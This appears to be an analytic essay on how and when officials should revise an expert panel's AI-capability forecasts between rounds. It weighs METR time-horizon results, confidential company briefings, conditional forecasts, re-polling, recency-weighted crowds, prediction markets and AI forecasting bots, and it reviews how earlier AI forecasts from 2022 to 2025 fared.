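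Measurements of AI capabilities can be very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, Cotra had forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March, after one new measurement, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally. This is a sensible way to treat a noisy measurement, because the exact figure may be doubtful even when the direction is fairly clear.

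Some of the known errors matter less to the official than they seem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is more than the jump from 1.5 to 3.1 hours. But LEAP's question was about METR's own measure, so an error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor also inflates the April baseline and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

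A favourable measurement error that affects only one model doesn't cancel out. A record estimate is especially likely to contain such an error, because ranking noisy estimates tends to put the models with favourable errors at the top. If a perfect measurement of Mythos would have given 2.5 hours, the reset forecast should have been about 5.3 hours instead of 6.6.

One doubling may also not be as hard as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of that time, so the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than the one from 3 minutes to 30. The panel's baseline and the Mythos result are both above 30 minutes, so counting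 in doublings is reasonable here, though it would have misled an official a few years ago, when horizons were only minutes long.

#### Whether the panel already expected a jump

Time horizons jump when a company releases a strong model and METR measures it, and members of the panel knew this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who sits on the panel, dates the three-hour result to April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. Members who answered late in April could have heard about the model and guessed that a high measurement was coming.

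If so, the calculation of 6.6 hours uses the wrong growth rate. Suppose members expected the next measurement to be 2.5 hours and the record to rise slowly from there to 3.4 by December. Then the news was only the difference between 2.5 and 3.1, and raising the forecast in proportion gives 4.2 hours. The members' written reasons are the best place to find out what they expected. An official who can't tell could adjust the forecast partway. Moving 58% of the way from 3.4 to 6.6 hours, measured in doublings, gives 5.0 hours, and moving 18% gives 3.8.

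Later evidence favours raising the forecast but doesn't settle by how much. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. This is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 3.4 hours, which would have required progress to nearly stop after May.

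Todd's own forecast in the round was 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in late October Todd considered it on track. The official who moved to 5.0 or 6.6 hours in May therefore probably improved on the panel. But a case remembered for its surprise is bound to make people who reacted to surprises look good, and one such case can't show what D usually is.

If a ministry asked the panel how much research AI can do unaided, rather than how well it does on METR's tasks, the same news should move the forecast less. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark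 trend would predict. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear criteria that a computer can check. An official can therefore double a benchmark forecast after a benchmark result and barely change a forecast about jobs.

### Private information

In the time-horizon case, every member of the panel could read METR's result on the day the official did, so another round would have removed the official's advantage. Private information is the strongest ground for an override. If a company has briefed the government in confidence, the panel won't have that information at the next round either, so waiting for it to report again gains nothing.

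Suppose an AI company, while testing an unreleased model, finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It briefs the government in confidence and plans to announce the discovery months later.

Suppose a panel had put the chance of AI finding such a weakness by the end of the year at 10%. An official who had been in the briefing would have known that the right number was close to 100%. The briefing almost answered the question, so there was very little room to misread it. With D at 1 and N + B² down to 0.05, the best w is 0.95, which is almost a full override. The briefing would have been far less decisive for a related question, such as whether criminals would soon be able to exploit the weakness, because a known flaw may be hard to turn into a working attack.

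Outside evaluators learn some things well before the public. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR published this nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November, so anyone with access to the observations in October knew something about the frontier that a panel answering that month did not.

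Public and private accounts of the same facts sometimes differ in emphasis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. A reader of the public version couldn't have told whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

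METR's larger investigation shows both the value and the limits of private evidence. On 5 November, Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. An official with the full version would have had much evidence that no panel could see. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Access to more evidence doesn't reduce N to zero when the people who know the material best disagree about what it means.

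Private evidence doesn't always surprise outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes in response to METR's findings because people inside the companies had been warning of short timelines for months. Those public warnings gave outsiders some evidence of what the companies knew privately. Others who follow the field closely made large revisions, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. An official with a confidential briefing should therefore ask how much of it the panel had already inferred, and adjust the forecast only for the rest.

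#### The problem of checking

Outsiders can't check a private reason for revising a forecast. When a minister raises a forecast because of METR's published time horizons, anyone can redo the calculation and point out mistakes. But a minister who cites evidence that can't be shared may have had a decisive briefing, a vague impression from a company visit or no evidence at all, and outsiders can't tell which. People who favour deferring to the panel can add that a minister could use the same excuse to ignore any forecast that was inconvenient.

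The company that supplies the information can also introduce bias. It decides what to show the government and when, and it may gain from the resulting policy. Even METR worked under similar conditions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November assessment, and it could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final version.

Supporters of revision have some answers, though none works in every case. Another body can examine the same evidence and publish its conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew that something important was missing.

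Hall's question suggests a more direct remedy, which is to brief a few panel members in confidence and ask them for new forecasts, so the official doesn't have to guess what the panel would say. Companies may refuse to allow this, however. Anthropic said its redactions protect information that could speed up other AI developers, and some of LEAP's experts work in the AI industry.

Failing that, the official can write down the panel's number, the new number and the secret reason for the change, and have an auditor hold the record until the information becomes public. In the imagined cryptography case, outsiders could check the record once the company announced its discovery. The evidence that Anthropic redacted has no release date, and Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena it.

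## The case for leaving revisions to rules, markets and AI forecasters

An auditor who holds a minister's secret reasons can check them later, but until then the ministry plans around a number the minister chose. People who hold the third view want the forecast to change when news arrives, but they don't want the person who will use it to decide by how much, because that person is a single noisy forecaster who may also want a particular answer. Several other methods can update the forecast between rounds, though some have much better evidence than others.

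### Conditional forecasts

The panel can do part of the revision in advance, during a regular round. Suppose the organisers ask for the chance that some harmful use of AI will become practical within two years. They also ask what that chance would be if METR published an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours before July, and what it would be if METR didn't. The panel answers 20% overall, 45% with such a result and 12% without it. If METR publishes one before July, the official replaces 20% with 45%. This isn't an override, because the panel set both numbers beforehand.

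The answers also reveal how likely the panel thought E was. The overall forecast has to be the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of E, here called q:

0.20 = 0.45q + 0.12(1 − q)

q = 0.08 / 0.33 ≈ 0.24

So the panel gave E a 24% chance. Going from 20% to 45% means the panel considered E about 3.3 times as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't. An official who feels the news calls for 70% would have to defend a ratio of about 9.

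The forecast should also fall gradually towards 12% as time passes without E happening. If E was equally likely to happen at any time before the deadline and hasn't happened by the halfway point, its remaining chance is 14% and the forecast should be about 17%.

Published figures may not fit this arithmetic, because organisers often report medians. Suppose three members give E chances of 10%, 20% and 80%. Their forecasts of the harm are 90%, 50% and 40% with E, and 10%, 20% and 5% without it, which makes 18%, 26% and 33% overall. Each member's forecasts are consistent, but the medians are 26% overall, 50% with E and 10% without it. Those medians imply a 40% chance of E, although the median forecast of E was 20%. Organisers should therefore ask for the chance of E directly instead of leaving officials to infer it.

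Some conditions are much more useful than others. If the panel's numbers are right, learning whether E happened improves the expected Brier score by

q(1 − q) × (0.45 − 0.12)² ≈ 0.020

If E had a 2% chance and would still raise the forecast to 45%, the improvement would be about 0.001. A condition therefore has to be reasonably likely as well as informative, which rules out most of the dramatic scenarios people ask about.

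The number of questions grows quickly with the number of events. Three yes-or-no events can combine in eight ways, but a LEAP round has only five or six questions. If the panel gave 45% with E and 40% with another event, F, it still hasn't given a forecast for when both happen. Adding the two shifts in log-odds gives 69%, but that is right only if E and F are independent evidence. If both happened because one company released one strong model, the answer should be closer to 45%.

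E can also happen in a way nobody had in mind. METR might publish a 40-hour estimate with a very wide confidence interval, or for a model too expensive for criminals to use, and the rule would still produce 45%. Supporters accept some of these mistakes because letting officials set the rule aside whenever E looks unusual would give them back the power to override.

### Asking the panel again

The organisers can set a trigger for re-polling the panel instead of guessing in advance how it would respond. For example, they might promise to re-poll members within a week whenever a result beats the panel's 75th-percentile forecast.

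Even if the panel is perfectly calibrated, one outcome in four should land above the 75th percentile, so a ministry applying that threshold to 20 such questions should expect about five re-polls by chance. A 95th-percentile trigger would cut this to about one, but the organisers would have to ask the panel for 95th percentiles.

Organisers can re-poll 30 randomly chosen members instead of the whole panel. If members' forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of those 30 has a standard error of 3.7 points, which could hide a modest response to the news. Averaging the change in each member's forecast can give a more precise estimate. If those changes have a standard deviation of only 8 points, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. The organisers can then add the average change to the full panel's old average. They should draw the 30 names before the news arrives,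 because members who volunteer afterwards may be the ones it impressed most.

Any list of triggers is limited to the kinds of news that somebody thought of beforehand. Triggers based on test scores would have missed the US government's decision in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

Two official bodies can respond between reports without such a list. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. The report first appeared in January 2025, but the group decided that a yearly report couldn't keep pace with the field and began to publish shorter Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new evidence on capabilities, and the second, a month later, covered safeguards and risk management. A Key Update describes evidence but doesn't revise a panel's probability, so an official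 who wants a number still has to work out how much the evidence should change the panel's forecast.

Under Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then use its powers to assess the matter. Others must still produce any new estimate, but the experts can raise an alert about something that nobody predicted. A forecasting panel could similarly let any ten members call a re-poll if they give their reasons in writing. This would reintroduce judgement, but the people exercising it wouldn't be spending the ministry's budget.

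### Giving newer forecasts more weight

Some forecasting platforms let people revise whenever they like, so after news breaks the organisers have a mixture of old and new forecasts. Using only the new ones takes the news into account but loses much of the benefit of averaging. Suppose 100 people have forecast, each with an independent random error of 20 percentage points, and 20 of them did so after the news. The typical random error is 2 points for the average of all 100 forecasts and 4.5 points for the average of the newest 20. Dropping the 80 older forecasts improves accuracy on average only if the news moved the right answer by more than 5 points.

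*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) studies this trade-off between recency and crowd size. It uses volunteers' forecasts of geopolitical events weeks or months ahead and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which looks up to several years ahead. Two simple rules from this work are to keep only the newest 20% of forecasts and to shrink each forecast's weight exponentially as it ages. Both rules discount forecasts by age alone, whether or not anything has happened since they were made.

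Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, in *Kairosis*, propose a method that discounts old forecasts heavily only if newer ones look different. It works as follows:

1. Put the forecasts in order of arrival. The method measures time in forecasts instead of days, so a busy afternoon can count for more than a quiet month.
2. Assume a one-in-ten chance, between each forecast and the next, that something happened to change people's minds. Before looking at the numbers, this makes a recent change more likely to be the latest one than an old change.
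3. For every possible moment of change, sort the forecasts before and after it into five equal bins, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Calculate how probable those counts would be if the two groups came from separate distributions.
4. Multiply each result by the starting probability from step 2, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the possible moments add up to one.
5. Weight each forecast by the probability that it came after the most recent change, and take the weighted median.

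In step 3, the probability of the later group's counts is

4! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! × n₅! / (N + 4)!

where n₁ to n₅ are the numbers in the bins and N is their total. Four later forecasts in a single bin give 0.014, but four in four different bins give 0.0006. The formula therefore favours a moment after which people agree with each other. For the earlier group, the method uses a version that expects more disagreement, since old forecasts may span several previous changes.

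Suppose ten people say 10% and the next four say 50%. The method gives a 54% chance that the latest change came exactly between the two groups. It assigns a weight of 0.30 to the last old forecast and 0.85 to the first new one, and the weighted median is 50%. The plain median is still 10%. The median under exponential weighting with the same one-in-ten assumption is also 10%, because the ten old forecasts together outweigh the four new ones.

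Hassoun and colleagues tested the method on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The questions stayed open for 145 days on average and attracted an average of 893 forecasts. Each method combined the forecasts made by an early, a middle and a late date, with these results:

| Weighting, with the median of the weighted forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| All forecasts equal | 0.143 |
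| Kairosis | 0.137 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 |
| Exponential discounting | 0.151 |

Kairosis improved on the plain median by about 4%, a small but useful gain. Exponential discounting did worse than ignoring the forecasts' dates, probably in part because it gives more than half the weight to the newest seven forecasts, even when hundreds are available. An official who discounts old forecasts could easily make the combined forecast worse, even with a discount that sounds reasonable.

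The method detects changes in the forecasts without access to the news. Hassoun and colleagues show four questions on which it quickly followed a crowd that was moving in the right direction. On four others, it followed a crowd that was moving in the wrong direction, perhaps because people had overreacted.

A more basic problem is that a panel answering in rounds produces no forecasts between rounds, so there is nothing to reweight. The method could help when news breaks during a round, if enough members answer after it breaks. METR's Mythos result, for example, came out three days before LEAP's spring round closed. For news between rounds, the organisers would have to let members update at any time, and the few who did might not be typical of the rest.

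### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Anyone who thinks the price doesn't yet reflect the news can trade at any hour and profit if they are right.

The closest test of a market against a periodic official forecast comes from weather. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used five years of prices for seven American cities from Kalshi, a US exchange. In six of the cities, the market beat the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. Across all seven, the market's typical error was already about 10% lower than the official forecast's after the first hour of trading. From one posting to the next, the official forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the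 market moved towards it, so traders were mostly ahead of the next release.

Supporters of this view hope a market could do that for an AI panel. But nobody can practice forecasting AI in 2030 the way temperature traders can practice their forecasts. People who trade on tomorrow's temperature find out the next day whether they were right, and can try the same kind of question again hundreds of times a year.

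Broader evidence comes from the study of about a million forecasts that the EconoTimes described. The forecasts came from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, the last of which is a poll instead of a market. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, attributes the study to Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead, and objects that good calibration doesn't show that a market has much information. An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when information was scarce, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a forecast long before the event.

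*A Tel Aviv University Study*, a Hebrew article by Blizovsky (2026), reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. The panels in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave probabilities that were too low for AI. An official who switches from a panel to a market could therefore replace one bias with its opposite. However, technology is a broad category, and the platforms' bias may not hold for AI benchmarks.

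Markets also don't always beat professional surveys. Diercks, Katz and Wright studied Kalshi's forecasts of US economic data. According to Klement on Investing's *Can prediction markets predict?*, they found that the forecasts were unbiased and contained information that surveys of economists lacked, but weren't necessarily more accurate than the surveys.

#### Thin markets and first reactions

According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, the interests of bettors and readers match best when markets are used to monitor risks, such as a bank failure or a measles outbreak. The article counts 2,821 such markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $3.8 billion in trading. A ministry's question about a specialised AI capability may attract very little trading, or have no market at all.

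A market's price is easy to move when there are few traders. If only $5,000 worth of contracts are on offer at prices between 20 and 40 cents, anyone with $5,000 can buy them all and push the implied chance to 40%. A firm hoping to sell the ministry its 30 million safeguard might consider that cheap. Large markets have a similar problem. DL News reports research finding that much of the volatility on Polymarket came from traders reacting to each other, and that one big trader could move a whole market because the platform doesn't cap positions.

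First reactions can be a poor guide too. When a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship made the news in May 2026, a Polymarket price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that the price later fell to 5%. The fall doesn't prove that 19% was wrong at the time, since reassuring evidence may have arrived later. But an official who had copied the first price into a plan would soon have been relying on a probability nearly four times the market's current one.

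Market prices are also distorted when an event is years away. At 4% interest, a guaranteed $1 in four years is worth about 85 cents today, so a contract that pays $1 in four years if an event with a 20% chance happens should sell for about 17 cents rather than 20, unless the exchange pays interest on traders' money.

A rule can avoid some of these problems by using the change in a related market's probability instead of its level. Suppose the market averaged 30% in the fortnight before the panel's round closed and 45% in the latest fortnight. That is a rise of 0.65 in log-odds, and adding it to the log-odds of the panel's 20% forecast gives 32%. The panel's judgement still sets the starting point, a steady bias in the market largely cancels out, and averaging over two weeks reduces the effect of a brief spike or a single purchase. The ministry has to name the market and the period in advance,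 because somebody who chooses among several markets afterwards can usually find one that moved the way they wanted.

#### Continuous polls

Forecasters in a continuous poll don't stake money, so nobody can shift the forecast by spending more, and interest rates don't affect it. On Metaculus, the headline forecast is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. This median has ranked among the top ten forecasters on the site over every two-year period since 2016. But a poll changes only if people return to the question, and they may not do that for an obscure AI question two years from its deadline.

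A ministry could set up a small standing poll and pay its members to return. It could recruit them from markets, since Atanasov and colleagues found that markets were as good as polls at identifying people who would do well in a small elite poll.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can produce a forecast within an hour, as often as anyone wants, and few people expected them to forecast well this soon. The clearest record of their progress is FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus compares forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters.

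Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how Metaculus compared forecasting bots with professionals from January to April 2026. There were 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus used 198 questions to choose the ten best bots, then compared them as a team with the professionals on the other 99. This prevented the same lucky results from both getting a bot chosen and raising the team's score. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had the last 90 minutes. Neither group could see the other's forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

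The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to what happened divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
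| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two groups were equally accurate. The 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the spring results are also consistent with a modest lead for either side.

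A ministry would have to choose its bots carefully. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. The ministry would have to choose its team before seeing any forecasts on the question it cares about, for the same reason that it has to name its market in advance.

FutureEval also doesn't test revision directly. Metaculus doesn't require bots to update their forecasts in these tournaments, so the scores measure the quality of fresh forecasts. That may be enough for an official, who can have a bot make a fresh forecast after the news. But two runs of the same bot can differ by chance, and the official could mistake that difference for the effect of the news. A better method would be to run the bots many times with the news and many times without it, then apply the average difference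 to the panel's forecast. The runs without the news would need a search tool that can't find anything published after the panel's round closed.

#### Bots that follow the market

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a different test. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The best system, Cassi AI's, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). It was also the first AI system to rank above them on the market questions.

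The human forecasts in this comparison were old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, working largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a financial stake in the comparison, but the institute itself warned that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

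A more serious concern for a ministry is that the bots may add nothing to the market price. ForecastBench gives most entrants a recent price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who submitted only that price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

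Dominus also compared ForecastBench's baseline models with and without the market price. The models scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, the latter barely better than answering 50% every time. These models are weaker than the leading systems, which can search for evidence. Still, the result is a reason for caution about AI forecasts on AI questions that have no active market, which are the questions a ministry would most want help with.

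Forecasts can resemble market prices without copying them, as Dominus notes, because two good forecasters will often agree. But Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which the AI system did as well as the market and, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. If a bot uses market prices and traders use its forecasts, a ministry that finds both at 40% has less confirmation than it seems. A rule that raises the forecast once for the market and again for the bot would count the same evidence twice.

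#### Long-range questions about AI

FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by May 2026. Some were about AI, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March, but a good record on those is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 will be. The AI models behind the weekly Automated AI Risk Outlook at least forecast the right subjects, but nobody will be able to score most of their forecasts for years.

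For now, AI forecasters may be more useful for conditional forecasts that a human panel has no time to make. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a single probability rarely helps decision-makers, who also need to know what would make an event more or less likely. He adds that asking people to analyse every alternative is often too slow and expensive. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, and acknowledges that they are sometimes overconfident and miss connections. A panel could check a sample of an AI forecaster's conditional forecasts during the round and reject the set if too many looked wrong.

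A ministry could also test the bots on long-range questions within a year by asking them each month to predict the panel's next median. Each new round would show how much of the panel's shift the bots had anticipated and how large their errors were. The ministry needs to know both to decide how far to move towards the bots' forecasts. Bots trained this way would learn to repeat any bias the panel has, so the ministry would still have to score the panel's forecasts as its questions resolved.

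## How quickly AI forecasts go out of date

An official, a rule or a market can improve a panel's forecast by revising it only if the right answer has moved since the panel gave its own. In the formula for partial adjustment, D measures how far the right answer typically moves. Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to estimate D roughly, and it varies enormously between kinds of question.

### Forecasts made in 2022, 2024 and 2025

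The oldest of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
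| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four questions weren't independent, because faster improvement in language models would raise all four results together. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied a 1 in 500 chance of all four outcomes, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

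Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. So some forecasts badly needed revision within three years, while others made by the same people in the same months needed none.

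Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey with a much shorter horizon. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Question | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
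|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
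| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is a much better record than the tournament's. More than a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five AI tests, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, which is close to good calibration, but on revenue only 58% did.

The respondents weren't typical experts, however. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They may have predicted benchmark results well partly because they expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast, although Epoch AI found that respondents with longer timelines did at least as well.

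LEAP's members are more like the people a ministry would consult, and some of their forecasts went out of date much faster. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. According to Todd, AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so it passed the experts' median forecast more than three years before 2030.

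The panel's revenue forecasts were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. By July, the two companies had reached $100 billion, 11% above the forecast with five months of the year left.

Todd's own FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, and he gives two reasons it was so far off. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but nobody could be sure in early 2025 that this would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster sees the first rise and then adds two points a year, their forecasts will be too low almost immediately. An official can check members' written reasons for this mistake without waiting for any news.

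### What one announcement did to a survey

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%, but this accuracy was partly luck. About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which it said had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous record was 2%. People who answered before the announcement made very different forecasts from those who answered after it, and the overall median combines both groups.

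Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was around 10% above. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues say the earlier median was already below o3's score. The early group therefore expected about 11% for the end of 2025, and the late group expected about 51%. AI passed the early group's one-year forecast within weeks.

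The announcement raised the median forecast by about 40 points, when a rise of about 30 would have been right. Forecasters who had heard the news overreacted but were still much more accurate than those who hadn't, with an error of 10 points instead of 30. An official holding the early group's 11% forecast would have done best by moving three quarters of the way to the late group's forecast. That fraction is well above the 0.58 and 0.18 calculated earlier for a hypothetical official, though one event can't establish what the right fraction usually is.

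The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting later, because the two medians come from different people, and those who answered late may have been more optimistic to begin with. Binksmith and colleagues found that later forecasts were generally more optimistic on RE-Bench too, but the published accounts give both medians only for FrontierMath.

The news was also hard to use because the scores OpenAI announced differed from those the survey counted. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, but the survey was scored on Epoch AI's measurements, and the highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 19%. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because the model had five attempts at each problem. Under their rules, the best score in December 2024 was 62%. Some respondents who forecast 88% had reasoned upward from 71.7%, which may help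 explain why this was the only benchmark on which the survey's forecast was too high.

Respondents also relied on outdated figures unrelated to o3. AI Digest told them that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the median respondent had added the same 27 points to the correct baseline, the forecast would have been 72%, halving the error. The $4.7 billion revenue baseline relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give $21.8 billion, removing two fifths of the shortfall.

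An official who finds an outdated baseline can recalculate the forecast from the current figure and keep the panel's growth estimate, as in the Mythos case. This is about the safest revision available, but it would not have fully corrected the revenue forecast, because revenue grew by nearly 4.8 times.

A forecast can also go out of date because the measure it predicts is discontinued. The survey asked about four risk ratings that OpenAI published for its models. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the rating system and dropped the persuasion rating, so nobody could check the 40% forecast for it.

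### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In a LEAP survey run between 18 August and 15 September 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

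Forecasts from other groups varied widely. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Todd dates the survey to December 2024 and says its median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, although that question also requires a peer-reviewed publication. On another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, whenever that happened.

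AI researchers didn't expect slow progress on every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes AI Impacts' previous survey, in which 2,778 researchers collectively gave at least a 50% chance that AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Respondents to the next survey gave a date for mathematics that turned out to be 28 years too late. An official couldn't sensibly apply that correction to every forecast, because it would move the website date to 2000.

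#### May to November 2026

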